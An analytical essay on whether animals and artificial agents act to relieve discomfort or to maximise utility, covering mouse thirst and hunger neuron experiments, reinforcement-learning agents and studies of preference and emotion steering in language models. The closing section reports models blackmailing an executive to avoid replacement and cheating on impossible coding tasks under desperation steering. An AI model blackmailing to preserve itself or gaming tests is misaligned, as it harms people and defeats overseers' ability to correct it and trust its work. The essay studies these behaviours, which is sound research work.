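Mice can't rate their cravings as people can, but neuroscientists can find the neurons that signal a need and turn them on or off without giving the animal food or water. If hunger and thirst drive animals to act because they are unpleasant, an animal should work to end the signal even when the work brings no food or water.

### The switch-off test

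An experimenter can activate the neurons that signal thirst in an animal that has drunk its fill, and give it a lever that pauses those neurons. The lever delivers no water, so an animal that learns to press it is working to end the signal. Psychologists regard such learning as the defining sign of negative reinforcement.

Researchers can control the neurons with optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons sensitive to light. They give the neurons the gene for a light-sensitive protein, often with a virus, then shine a laser through a thin fibre in the brain to make the neurons fire or stop firing.

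The discomfort-driven model predicts that the animal will learn to press the lever, provided that the neurons' activity produces the discomfort. A utility-maximising model is compatible with either result, because it can assign the activity a negative utility or none. Pressing therefore doesn't count against utility maximisation. It shows that relief can motivate an animal, which counts against theories in which need works only by making food or water more attractive, because under those theories the animal would gain nothing by pressing.

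### Thirst neurons

Leib, Zimmerman and colleagues (2017), in *The Forebrain Thirst Circuit Drives Drinking through Negative Reinforcement*, ran this test on three small, connected areas of the mouse brain. Two lie outside the blood-brain barrier, so their neurons can monitor the blood directly. The third receives signals from both. When the experimenters stimulated thirst neurons in any of the three, mice drank heavily and chose water over a salt solution.

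The mice also learned to press the lever that paused the laser, and mostly ignored a second lever that did nothing. On average, they pressed 169 and 134 times, respectively, to pause stimulation in the two areas that monitor the blood, and 850 times in the third area. Control mice, whose neurons lacked the light-sensitive protein, pressed little or not at all.

Stimulation can show only what a group of neurons is able to do. Recordings help show what the neurons do when an animal is really thirsty. In thirsty mice, the neurons in one of the areas are highly active, and their activity falls with each lick of water until it reaches its normal level and the mouse stops drinking. Ordinary drinking thus causes the same change that Leib's mice pressed a lever to get, as Hull's theory would predict.

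The results were less clear-cut when Leib and colleagues stimulated the fibres that run from the third area to three other regions, one region at a time.

| Stimulated | Mice drink | Blood pressure rises | Mice avoid the place | Mice press to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons in the third area | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Their fibres to the paraventricular hypothalamus | yes | yes | yes | no |
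| Their fibres to the lateral hypothalamus | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Their fibres to the paraventricular thalamus | yes | no | no | no |

Leib and colleagues suggest that each pathway carries only part of the unpleasant signal, which would explain why mice did not press to stop stimulation of a single pathway. This may be right for the two hypothalamic pathways, since mice did avoid having them stimulated. It is less convincing for the pathway to the thalamus, because stimulating it made mice drink without any sign that they disliked the stimulation. Some drinking may therefore not depend on escaping anything unpleasant.

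The table also shows that mice avoided only the kinds of stimulation that raised their blood pressure, so they may have disliked the rise in blood pressure, or something that accompanies it, rather than thirst. Three pathways are too few to decide this. An experimenter could test it by raising blood pressure with a drug, without stimulating the thirst neurons, and seeing whether mice worked to end the rise.

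### Hunger neurons

The best-known hunger neurons are in the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain. Neuroscientists call them AgRP neurons, after agouti-related protein, which they produce. They become more active when a mouse goes without food, and activating about 800 of them is enough to make a mouse eat.

Betley, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Neurons for hunger and thirst transmit a negative-valence teaching signal*, found that mice came to avoid flavours and places paired with activity in AgRP neurons, and to prefer those paired with silencing the neurons. They concluded that animals learn which cues lead to food from the fall in an unpleasant signal, which would make hunger, like thirst, a case of relief.

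But AgRP neurons fail the switch-off test. Siemian, Arenivar and colleagues (2021) point out in *Hypothalamic control of interoceptive hunger* that food-restricted mice did not learn simple tasks that would have stopped the stimulation. In *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2016) repeated the test with six mice, which also did not work to turn the neurons off.

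The timing of AgRP activity is a further problem for the discomfort-driven model. The neurons stop firing within seconds after a mouse sees or smells food, often before its first bite. If their activity were the discomfort that eating relieves, the discomfort would often be gone before the mouse began to eat, leaving it no reason to start.

Chen and colleagues tested how neurons could cause eating after they had gone silent. They stimulated the neurons in well-fed mice with no food in the cage, turned off the laser and then provided food. One minute of stimulation raised the amount eaten from 0.14 to 0.34 grams. The effect grew with up to about 30 minutes of stimulation, and after an hour, mice ate almost as much as they did after a night without food. Waiting half an hour between the stimulation and the food reduced the effect only modestly.

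The mice also worked for food after the laser was off. Chen and colleagues required more lever presses for each pellet than for the last. After an hour of stimulation, mice pressed the food lever 223 times on average, and an inactive lever 28 times. So the stimulation did more than trigger chewing and swallowing.

Thirst neurons had no such lasting effect. Mice licked water about 508 times while the laser activated these neurons, compared with 3 times in unstimulated mice. But an hour of stimulation that ended before the water arrived did not make mice drink more. Chen and colleagues infer that AgRP neurons, unlike thirst neurons, build up a longer-lasting signal somewhere else in the brain, but they did not identify the signal.

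If this lasting signal is the unpleasant part of hunger, a mouse that wanted relief might still fail the switch-off test. Pressing the lever would stop the AgRP neurons, but the discomfort would fade over many minutes, too slowly for the mouse to connect the relief with the press. The test was even harder for the food-restricted mice, because their own hunger would have kept their AgRP neurons active when the laser paused. The failure is therefore weaker evidence against relief than the success of the thirst experiment is for it. A fairer test would use well-fed mice and a lever that stopped the lasting signal itself, once someone finds that signal.

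Mice can more easily associate slow relief with a place, because they stay there while it happens. In *Acute inhibition of hunger-sensing AgRP neurons promotes context-specific learning in mice*, researchers began stimulating the AgRP neurons of well-fed mice in their home cage, continued for the first ten minutes in a test chamber that contained no food, and then stopped. When the mice later got tasty food in that chamber and in another, they ate more where the stimulation had ended.

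If relief made the chamber attractive, we would expect the mice to spend more time there, but the experimenters measured how much they ate. Outside the laboratory, AgRP activity usually drops because food has appeared, so the mice may have taken the drop as a sign of food and learned that the chamber was a place to eat. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by letting the mice choose between the two chambers with no food in either.

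Chen and colleagues found that AgRP activity can also make a flavour more attractive, which seems to contradict Betley's findings. They offered mice calorie-free strawberry and orange gels. For four days, each mouse got its less preferred gel after half an hour of AgRP stimulation and its preferred gel after a sham session, and its preference reversed. Timing probably explains the difference, since Chen's mice tasted the gel after the stimulation, while Betley's mice came to avoid flavours they tasted during it.

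Chen and colleagues explain the reversal by saying that earlier AgRP activity makes food more rewarding. But the mice got the gel just as the stimulation ended, so they may have connected it with relief. Adding a half-hour wait before the gel would help decide between these explanations. If AgRP activity makes flavours more rewarding for as long as it makes mice eat more, the preference should still reverse. If the mice had connected the gel with the end of stimulation, the wait should weaken the effect.

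### Mice that make themselves hungry

Chen and colleagues also let mice turn on their own hunger neurons, called AgRP neurons, by pressing a lever that triggered five seconds of laser stimulation. Mice that had learned to use the lever with food available pressed it repeatedly, in bouts followed by eating, although they could eat whenever they liked. They ate 1.5 grams when the lever worked and 0.39 grams when the experimenters disconnected it from the laser. Mice that had trained without food hardly pressed the lever, so the stimulation was not rewarding in itself.

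Under the strict discomfort rule, a well-fed mouse should never press a lever that makes it hungry. Keramati and Gutkin's far-sighted agent wouldn't press it either. Suppose a press raises the drive from 0 to 4 and eating then returns it to 0. The agent loses 4 and gains 4 one step later. At $g = 0.9$ its total reward is $-4 + 3.6 = -0.4$, so it does better not to press. In a model where reward is only a fall in drive, creating a need in order to satisfy it is never worthwhile.

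A utility-maximising animal might make itself hungry before a meal, just as people take a walk before dinner to work up an appetite. If a meal has a utility of 2 for a full mouse and 8 for a hungry one, and being hungry lowers utility by 3, the mouse gains 3 by making itself hungry first. Such behaviour is the clearest evidence so far that hunger adds to the value of food beyond the relief that food brings.

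The result still doesn't clearly support the utility-maximising model, because mice that had trained with food kept pressing after the experimenters took the food away, even though pressing now made them hungry with nothing to eat. A mouse that compared expected outcomes should have stopped once it saw that there was no food. These mice seem to have learned to value the stimulation itself during training, so their earlier pressing may not have involved a forecast of a better meal either. A defender of the discomfort-driven model could add that the mice remembered the relief of eating and forgot the hunger that came before it. That would explain the pressing, but the defender would have to give up the assumption that the mice count rises in drive as well as falls.

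### Dopamine and the pull of food

In *A hypothalamic circuit links hunger to mesolimbic dopamine to drive feeding*, Bacharach, Zappetti and colleagues (2026) measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in seeking rewards, to find out how hunger makes food more attractive. Dopamine, a chemical messenger, rises there briefly when an animal encounters food or a cue for food, and neuroscientists often treat the size of the rise as a sign of how strongly the food motivates the animal. The team activated AgRP neurons with a drug that affects only neurons carrying an engineered receptor.

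With no food present, AgRP activity did not raise the average level of dopamine, although brief bursts became slightly more frequent. When the experimenters put ordinary food in the cage, the dopamine response was much larger than usual. Reducing AgRP activity in food-restricted mice made this response smaller. Hunger therefore seems to make dopamine neurons more responsive without activating them by itself.

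Recordings from brain slices suggest that AgRP neurons act by reducing the inhibition that dopamine neurons receive. Dopamine neurons from mice with activated AgRP neurons received about 0.62 inhibitory signals per second, compared with 1.32 in control mice, while excitatory signals did not change. AgRP neurons do not connect directly to these dopamine neurons. Bacharach and colleagues traced the effect to the paraventricular hypothalamus, where AgRP neurons release neuropeptide Y, which quietens certain cells. When the experimenters quietened those cells directly, mice ate more and had a larger dopamine response to food.

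AgRP activity did not increase the response to everything. The response to a plastic tube fell slightly, though by too little to rule out chance, and the response to cocaine clearly fell. The tube is a weak comparison, because the mice had lived with it since the night before and had no reason to want it. Cocaine is a better one, because it normally raises dopamine strongly. Water would be better still, and *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger* reports a task with separate cues for food and water. Activating the mice's AgRP neurons during this task selectively increased their dopamine neurons' responses to the food cues.

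The dopamine response also depended on the mice's experience with the food. It was modest when they first encountered chocolate-flavoured pellets with their AgRP neurons active, and much larger two days later, after they had eaten the pellets. This resembles Balleine and Dickinson's finding that rats had to eat a new food while hungry before hunger made them work harder for it. But some of Bacharach's mice first ate the pellets in their home cage, without AgRP activation, so familiarity alone may have been enough to increase the response.

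Several of the experiments tested whether the dopamine response causes eating or merely accompanies it. Drugs that block dopamine in the nucleus accumbens reduced the eating that AgRP activity produced, without making the mice less active. Silencing dopamine neurons for the first five minutes after food arrived reduced how much mice ate over the next half-hour, but silencing them ten minutes later had no effect.

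In another version, the laser silenced dopamine neurons only when a mouse came within two inches of the food. The mice ate much less but approached the food just as often. Bacharach and colleagues suggest that the mice could still seek food but were less likely to start or continue eating it. The food was two or three inches in front of the mouse, so approaching it took little effort. Making the mice climb a barrier or press a lever would better test whether they still wanted it.

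Bacharach and colleagues conclude that hunger is unpleasant and that it makes eating more rewarding. Their own experiments support the claim about reward. They rely on earlier work, such as Betley's, for the claim that hunger is unpleasant, and did not test whether mice would avoid activity in AgRP neurons or work to end it.

### One model or a mixture

The discomfort-driven model can explain both why hunger is unpleasant and why food is more rewarding during hunger, so the greater reward does not by itself favour the utility-maximising model. On Keramati and Gutkin's account, the same portion of food can be more rewarding to a hungrier mouse because it relieves more discomfort. A larger dopamine response to food in hungry mice therefore fits this account as well as one in which hunger makes food taste better.

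The account can explain the smaller response to cocaine. Suppose the drive is the straight-line distance from the point where all targets are met, and cocaine relieves some other deficit of 3. In a mouse with no hunger, the drive falls from 3 to 0, a reward of 3. In a mouse with a hunger of 4, it falls from 5 to 4, a reward of only 1. However, it is unclear which deficit cocaine would relieve, since cocaine has no obvious set point.

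Calorie-free sweet drinks are a better way to separate pleasure from nourishment. Cassano, Barrile and colleagues (2025), in *AgRP neuron activity enhances reward-related consummatory behaviors during energy deficit in mice*, gave mice 40% of their usual food and offered them saccharin for four hours a day before feeding them. The underfed mice drank more saccharin over the following days, while mice that could eat freely for the rest of the day did not. Activating AgRP neurons made well-fed mice drink more saccharin, and inhibiting them made underfed mice drink less.

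In the underfed mice, saccharin may have become a signal that a meal was coming. This explanation is less likely for the well-fed mice, which had not had days of saccharin followed by a small meal. But a mouse might also drink saccharin because sweet foods usually contain calories, so the experiment doesn't establish whether AgRP activity makes sweetness more pleasant or makes relief seem more valuable.

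Siemian and colleagues got a different result when mice could choose between two sweet gels, one with calories and one without. The mice first filled up on the gel with calories. AgRP stimulation then made them eat more of that gel but not of the other. The results may have differed because these mice could get calories, whereas Cassano's had only saccharin. If so, AgRP activity directs mice towards food with calories when it is available, and otherwise makes them accept a sweet substitute.

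Siemian and colleagues also found that mice can eat without being in a state like hunger. They trained mice to press one lever for sugar pellets after 22 hours without food and a different lever after only one hour. When they then activated AgRP neurons in well-fed mice, more than 80% of the presses were on the 22-hour lever. Activating a group of neurons in the lateral hypothalamus can also make mice eat, including food without calories, but it did not have this effect on lever choice. The mice also spent more time where they received this stimulation.

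The evidence therefore favours the view that mice eat and drink both to relieve discomfort and to gain reward. Thirst neurons produce a state that mice work to end, while the lateral hypothalamic neurons produce eating and a state that mice seek out. AgRP neurons seem to have some of both effects. This counts against theories that all motivation is relief, and against theories that none of it is. But mixed motives are compatible with more than one rule for choosing between acts, and a utility-maximiser can value both the end of thirst and the taste of sugar.

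### Whether the mechanism matters

Some economists would say this evidence doesn't bear on their models. Milton Friedman argued in a 1953 essay that we should judge a theory by its predictions rather than by the realism of its assumptions. For example, a theory that assumes an expert billiards player solves the equations of motion may predict his shots well even if he knows no physics. On this as-if defence, a mouse may choose as if it were maximising utility, whatever its neurons are doing.

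Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, who also devised the model of temptation in which people choose between menus, went further in *The case for mindless economics* (2008). Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, find three claims in their argument. The first is that only evidence about choices should count in testing an economic theory. The second is that a theory's content is only what it implies about choices, so two theories with the same implications for choice are the same theory. The third is that a theory should describe choices as the maximisation of some function.

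If the second claim is right, then where the utility-maximising and discomfort-driven models predict the same choices, there is no fact about which is true. Dietrich and List reply that this confuses a theory's evidence with its subject. Archaeologists dig up pots and broken tools, but their theories are about how people lived. Similarly, choices can be evidence about a desire without being all we mean by it. Something we can't observe directly may also still exist, since physicists know electrons only by their effects.

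They also see no reason why choices should always be the only evidence. Better instruments have repeatedly let scientists observe what earlier generations could only guess at, and what people say or what happens in their brains may turn out to bear on economic theories too. This seems right for the question of what moves an agent. An economist who only wants to predict next month's bread sales may reasonably ignore neurons, but that decision about what to study doesn't show that two explanations of the same sales are identical.

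Someone who accepted only choices as evidence would still have to accept the switch-off test, because pressing a lever is a choice, even when its outcome is a pause in the firing of some neurons. Leib's lever presses would therefore count as evidence, though recordings of dopamine would not. The mice that pressed to make themselves hungry also made choices, and any theory of their behaviour has to explain those choices.

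The third claim would decide between the models by definition rather than by evidence. If every theory must take the form of maximising something, we could state the discomfort rule only by finding a function that its choices maximise. We can do that for a fixed bodily state, but the function has to change when the state changes. The discomfort-driven model adds the rule that determines which need governs choice, and therefore how the function changes.

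The economist Colin Camerer, who defends the use of brain data in economics, has compared it to the study of firms. Economists once treated a firm as a box that turned inputs into products. They later learned more about what firms do by studying the incentives and contracts inside them. On this view, knowledge of mechanism should be judged by whether it improves predictions about choices, which is Friedman's own standard.

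In the hunger experiments, a record of a mouse's past meals would not suggest that a minute of activity in certain neurons will make it eat more than twice as much, even after the activity has stopped. Nor would it suggest that silencing dopamine neurons matters in the first five minutes of a meal but not ten minutes later. A defender of the as-if approach could say that the theory is not meant to cover such interventions. That limit is fair if the defender sets it beforehand. But hunger, illness and appetite-changing drugs alter the same signals in ordinary life, so a theory that excludes every change in those signals will also exclude many ordinary choices.

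Dietrich and List agree with Gul and Pesendorfer that economists should not replace beliefs and desires with descriptions of neurons. Dietrich and List give the example of a man who goes to a café because he wants coffee and believes he can get it there. Wanting is a state of his mind, and they hold that we can't reduce an explanation at that level to one about his brain. Brain data can be evidence about what he wants, but finding active neurons isn't the same as finding a desire.

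### A relief mechanism that maximises utility

Even if every motive in a mouse's brain worked like thirst, as a signal the mouse tried to reduce, that would not show that the mouse follows the discomfort rule. A circuit could predict how much each act will lower each need signal, add up the reductions and pick the act with the largest total. It would act only to reduce these signals, yet its choices would maximise a stable utility function, the negative of the sum of its remaining need signals.

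In a second circuit, which follows the discomfort rule, the strongest need signal suppresses the others, and the animal picks the act that reduces that signal most. A mouse with either circuit would press a lever to pause its thirst neurons if nothing else was bothering it, so the switch-off test would give the same result for both. The circuits differ when there are two needs, as in the choice between the drink and the soup.

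An experimenter could use optogenetics to run the drink and soup experiment by stimulating neurons instead of offering drink and soup. This would require two groups of neurons that both pass the switch-off test, such as thirst neurons and a group that signals cold, if one can be found. The laser's pulse rate would set the strength of each signal, and the number of times the mouse pressed a lever to stop each one alone would put them on a common scale. One lever would then lower the thirst signal by 3 units, and another would lower it by 2 and the cold signal by 4.

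A mouse that attends only to its largest need would press the first lever when thirst was slightly stronger and the second when cold was slightly stronger, whereas a mouse that adds up relief would press the second in both cases. The experimenter could also start the signals at different levels and have the levers bring them to the same final levels, which would test for a maximiser that cares only about the final levels. Taste and digestion would not complicate the result, and the experimenter would not have to infer the mouse's needs from its choices in the test. Richman and colleagues did part of this when they activated thirst neurons in hungry mice, but their mice still chose between real food and water.

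One weakness of the experiment would be that laser pulses make many neurons fire together, which they may not do naturally. Another is that two signals might interact before they reach the part of the brain that controls choice. A defender of utility maximisation could still fit the result by letting utility depend in any way on the starting state. But the experimenter would have set that state directly, so the defender could no longer appeal to an unmeasured need unless the laser had accidentally produced one.

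### From avoidance to felt discomfort

Locke's uneasiness is something a person feels. Leib and colleagues showed that mice repeat whatever pauses the activity of their thirst neurons, which is negative reinforcement, but this doesn't show that the mice felt bad. A heating controller could also learn this way, by trying settings at random and repeating whichever lowered its error, and few people would say that it was uncomfortable.

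The case for feeling is much stronger in mice than in a heating controller. Thirst is unpleasant for people, mice share much of the relevant anatomy with us, and both species drink when their blood becomes too salty. It would be surprising if the same kind of signal felt bad to people and like nothing to mice. But this argument depends on how similar the two brains are and which parts produce feeling, so counting how often a mouse presses a lever adds little to it.

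Siemian and colleagues describe hunger as a subjective experience that researchers can only infer in rodents. Their two-lever task comes as close as any to having mice report whether they are hungry. The mice could evidently detect the state that AgRP stimulation produced, and it resembled the state after a day without food. Yet in a separate test, the same kind of stimulation did not make mice leave the place where they received it. Siemian and colleagues point out that earlier experiments had found avoidance only after several pairings. So a mouse can recognise a state without promptly avoiding it, and it may avoid a state but not work to end it. If hunger is a feeling in mice, it is hard to say which of these behaviours would measure how bad it is.

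People are better subjects for this question because they can describe what they feel. Thirsty volunteers could rate how unpleasant their thirst was while working for sips of water. If a drug stopped thirst from bothering them, and they still worked as hard for water when its taste gave them no pleasure, then something other than felt discomfort would be motivating them, which would count against Locke. It would not count against the discomfort rule itself, because the rule as stated compares deficits with their targets and requires no feeling.

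## What this means for describing artificial agents

Researchers can read an artificial agent's program, which they can't do with a mouse. If an engineer wrote the agent's reward rule, researchers can check whether the reward depends on deficits instead of inferring it from the agent's choices. But a single program can fit both models of action. Language models, which learn to write by predicting human text, get most of their behaviour from training, so their code reveals little about why they choose as they do.

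### An agent built to look after itself

The simulated agent in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* moves around a flat world with resources at fixed places. Its internal levels drift even when it does nothing, so it must keep correcting them. It also gets tired, and past a certain level of fatigue it can only sleep. Its drive is the straight-line distance between its internal levels and their targets, and its reward at each moment is the rate at which that drive is falling.

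Let $V$ be the agent's total discounted reward, $J$ its total discounted drive and $d$ its drive now. With a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1,

$$V = d + \ln(\gamma)\,J.$$

Since $\ln(\gamma)$ is negative, the policy with the smallest $J$ has the largest $V$. This extends Keramati and Gutkin's theorem to continuous time. We can therefore correctly describe the agent either as maximising reward or as keeping its deficits as small as it can over time.

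The program calculates only one of these quantities, $J$. It learns to estimate $J$ and how its body responds to each action, then usually takes the action that should keep $J$ lowest. The paper uses $J$ for convenience, because its equation needs one derivative fewer. A programmer could have used $V$ instead and aimed at the same policy.

However, the agent doesn't follow the strict discomfort rule. It combines all its needs into one drive, looks ahead, and has no threshold below which it doesn't act. Someone who knew only that it "reduces deficits" might wrongly expect it to ignore a coming shortage or to serve its largest need first.

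The blog post *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL* (2023) argues that homeostatic control could prevent many of the problems of pure maximisation. A target does remove one reason for excess, since a robot that needs 100 units of energy gains nothing from storing 1,000. But the same is true of a maximiser whose utility peaks at 100 units, and a robot that gives staying at 100 a very high priority might still lock everyone else out of the charging room. How extreme an agent's actions are depends on how it weighs deviations from its target against other things and how far ahead it plans, and the word "homeostatic" doesn't specify either.

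### When the sign of a reward matters

If an agent's task never ends, adding the same number to every reward changes nothing it does. With a discount factor $g$, adding $c$ to each reward raises the total for every policy by

$$c + gc + g^2c + \dots = \frac{c}{1-g}.$$

An engineer could make all of an agent's negative rewards positive by adding the same constant to each, and the agent would behave as before because the best policy would not change.

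If the agent can end the task, the same change can reverse its behaviour. Suppose $g = 0.9$ and the agent gets a fixed reward for each step it stays and nothing after it leaves.

| When the agent leaves | Total at −1 per step | Total at +1 per step |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 0 | 0 |
| After three steps | −2.71 | 2.71 |
| Never | −10 | 10 |

The agent leaves immediately if its reward is −1 per step, and stays for ever if it is +1. Engineers use this effect to get a robot to find the shortest way out of a maze, by giving it a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches the exit. If the reward were +1 per step, the robot would avoid the exit.

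Whether an agent leaves a state depends on how the reward for staying compares with what follows leaving. If the first agent expected −2 per step for ever after leaving, its return would be −20 if it left and −10 if it stayed, so it would stay. When an agent can stop, its choice can show that a state is worse than stopping. This resembles discomfort, but it isn't a deficit, since a robot with a full battery and a reward of −1 per step would leave although it lacks nothing.

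Two kinds of agent that behave alike in an endless task can also behave differently when they are able to leave. Suppose an agent has a drive of 10, which will fall to 4 and then to 0 if it stays. An agent rewarded for each fall in drive expects a discounted total of 9.6 from staying and nothing from leaving, so it stays. An agent penalised for its drive at each step expects −4 from staying and nothing from leaving, so it leaves. The designer could prevent this by treating departure as being stuck at a drive of 10 for ever, so that the second agent would expect −100 from leaving. Whether "maximises relief" and "minimises deficits" describe the same behaviour therefore depends on how the designer scores the end of the task.

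### Coherence without a goal

For many systems, nobody can find a reward that explains what they do by inspecting them, so observers have to start from behaviour. Some arguments about advanced AI begin with theorems showing that an agent with inconsistent preferences can accept a series of trades that is sure to leave it worse off. Proponents argue that a capable AI would avoid such losses, so it would behave like a utility maximiser and therefore pursue goals.

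In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued that the last step doesn't follow. One of his examples is a robot that only twitches. It perfectly maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to every history of the world in which it twitches at each moment and 0 to all others. This is the trivial utility function from the drunkard example, applied to whole histories instead of evenings. Nobody can exploit the robot through a series of trades, yet it isn't trying to achieve anything.

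Shah's argument doesn't show that advanced AI will lack goals. One could also assume that an AI's utility function is simple, or that it concerns the state of the world rather than the AI's own movements. An AI rewarded in training for winning games or finishing projects may well satisfy such an assumption. The evidence for its goals would then come from its training and its behaviour in new situations, not from coherence alone.

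Laurent Orseau, Simon McGregor McGill and Shane Legg proposed a way to weigh such evidence in *Agents and Devices*, also from 2018. They describe a "device" directly by a rule that turns inputs into outputs, and an "agent" by the function it optimises. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a system with behaviour $b$ is an agent:

$$P(\text{agent} \mid b) = \frac{P(b \mid \text{agent})\,P(\text{agent})}{P(b \mid \text{agent})\,P(\text{agent}) + P(b \mid \text{device})\,P(\text{device})}.$$

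To find $P(b \mid \text{agent})$, we average over the goals the agent might have, each weighted in advance. If an agent hypothesis allows every conceivable goal, each goal gets little weight, so the hypothesis gains little from being able to fit anything.

We can apply this to the nine choices between drink and soup. Under the agent hypothesis, the animal relieves its larger need, with an unknown weight on thirst, and we spread belief evenly over the ten records this permits. Under the device hypothesis, we split half the weight between two machines, each with one fixed output, and spread the other half over all 512 possible records. If we start with even odds and the animal's choices vary with its larger need, the probability that it is an agent rises to 99%. If it always takes the soup, the probability falls to 28%, because a machine with one output is a simpler explanation.

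The distinction between agents and devices doesn't match the one between maximisers and discomfort-driven agents. We could call an animal that follows the rule "if thirst exceeds hunger, take the drink" a device, because the rule is a short mapping from inputs to outputs, or an agent that maximises relief of its larger need. The classification depends on which descriptions each hypothesis includes and how much weight each description gets.

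Matt MacDermott, James Fox, Francesco Belardinelli and Tom Everitt took a different approach in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024). They ask how much better we can predict a system by assuming that it pursues a given utility function, compared with guessing at random. For a single choice among $n$ acts, the measure is

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U = \max_\beta\, \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\beta(a \mid s) - \log \tfrac{1}{n}\right], \qquad \pi_\beta(a \mid s) \propto e^{\beta\, EU(a,s)}.$$

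Here $s$ is the situation, $a$ is the act the system takes, and $\pi_\beta$ is an imperfect maximiser that favours acts with higher expected utility. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly it favours them, and we choose the value that best predicts the system's acts. If the utility function doesn't help us predict them, the score is zero.

With two options and logarithms to base 2, the highest possible score is 1 bit per choice. An animal that follows its larger need takes the drink in six conditions and the soup in three. A fixed utility function scores at most about 0.08 bits, by giving the drink a probability of two thirds every time. A utility function that assigns 1 to relieving the larger need scores the full 1 bit. The same animal therefore counts as barely or perfectly goal-directed depending on which utility function we use. If we let utility depend on the situation in any way, every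 fixed pattern of choices scores 1 bit, including the one with drinks only in the middle and corners of the grid.

For single choices, neither the measure nor the utility function can show whether a system is escaping something bad or pursuing something good. The measure is useful because, unlike a bare claim that a system "has goals", it makes explicit the dependence on the utility function and the range of situations.

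### Utility functions fitted to language models

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues fitted utility functions to language models in *Utility Engineering*, a 2025 paper. They wrote descriptions of 500 possible outcomes and repeatedly asked each model which of two it preferred. Since a model doesn't always give the same answer, they assigned each outcome $x$ an average utility $\mu_x$ and a variance $\sigma_x^2$. The probability that the model prefers $x$ to $y$ is then

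$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are 2 and 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose the first outcome about 84% of the time.

Larger models gave more consistent answers. In the largest, the chance that preferences among three outcomes formed a cycle fell below 1%. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions instead of offering two labelled options, the largest models chose the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

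These results are much more informative than a trivial utility function would be. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, but the fitted function has only 1,000 adjustable numbers, so the function would predict the answers badly if they were random or full of cycles. The models evidently have something like a stable ranking of these descriptions.

A utility function that fits an agent's answers provides little evidence for the utility-maximising model over the discomfort-driven one. If each question starts a new conversation, the agent is in much the same state every time, and a discomfort-driven agent in a fixed state would also rank options consistently. To tell the two models apart, researchers would have to ask the same questions after different histories, such as a run of successes or a run of failures. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) similarly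 argues that safety tests should include such histories, because a fresh conversation tests only one state.

We also can't tell from a good fit where the ranking comes from. A model might calculate a value for each outcome and compare them, or it might repeat a ranking that is common in human writing. Evidence that it calculates values would have to come from inside the model. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg and Kaiser, 2026) cites Gilg and co-authors, who found a direction in a model's internal activity that predicts its choices across different tasks and personas. Changing the activity along that direction also changed the choices, as we would expect if the direction represented something like a utility.

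Later studies have partly confirmed and partly qualified this coherence. A follow-up by some of the same researchers found that stated feelings, choices between experiences and decisions to end conversations agreed more in more capable models. But Berg and Kaiser also describe a 2025 study by Mikaelson and colleagues in which models' graded preferences about AI-specific outcomes often contradicted one another. Jhaveri and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar that found substantial incoherence even in capable models, though letting the models reason before answering reduced it.

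Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found in 2025 that models' answers to questions about values were unstable when the format changed. Forcing a model to choose between two options can also make indifference look like a preference, if the model leans slightly towards one but would pick neither if allowed. A utility function fitted to answers in one format may therefore describe only how the model responds to that format, and researchers should check it on others before calling it the model's values.

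### Changing a distress-like signal

Researchers can record a language model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They can also "steer" the model by adding a chosen pattern to those numbers. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) did both with Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*.

The researchers asked the model to write stories in which characters felt each of 171 emotions, fed the stories back to it, and averaged its activations for each emotion. From each of these averages, they subtracted the average across all emotions, which left a pattern called an emotion vector. To reduce the influence of unrelated features, they also removed the patterns that varied most in emotionally neutral text.

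The researchers then gave the model pairs drawn from 64 activities and asked which it would prefer. They scored its preferences with Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players by their results. They steered the model while it read half of the activities and left the other half unsteered as a control group. Steering with the "blissful" vector raised an activity's rating by an average of 212 points from its rating before steering, and steering with the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303.

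These effects on stated preference are large, but they fit a utility-maximising account at least as well as a discomfort-driven one. Steering the model while it read an option could have changed the value it assigned to that option. The effects don't show that the model chose in order to relieve a state it was already in.

The blackmail experiments seem closer to the discomfort-driven account. The model plays an email assistant at a fictional company and learns that another system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. An early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail in 22% of cases. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) reports that steering it towards desperation and away from calm raised this to 72%, while steering it the opposite way reduced it to 0%. Jhaveri and colleagues report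 that steering towards desperation also raised the rate of cheating on impossible programming tasks from 5% to 70%.

Other emotion vectors complicate the idea that more discomfort produces more drastic action. According to *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the study, reducing the "nervous" vector also increased blackmail. Nervousness is unpleasant in people, so if the model acted to relieve whatever was unpleasant, reducing nervousness should have reduced blackmail, but nervousness may instead inhibit it. Moderate anger also increased blackmail, but under strong anger the model told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage.

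Adding any strong pattern to a model's activations can disrupt it, so these experiments also need comparisons with random patterns of the same strength. *Steering blackmail through a model's emotional state* describes a small study of Google's Gemma 3 12B that included such comparisons. The model blackmailed in 67% of unsteered runs, 13% of runs steered towards calm and 80% of runs steered towards desperation. With only 15 to 20 runs per condition, the rise to 80% could easily be chance, but the fall to 13% is much harder to explain that way.

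At twice that strength, calm steering eliminated blackmail and left 73% of the outputs coherent, whereas four random patterns of equal strength left none coherent. Disruption alone therefore does not explain the effect of calm steering. There was no random comparison at the lower strength, where the calm result was cleanest.

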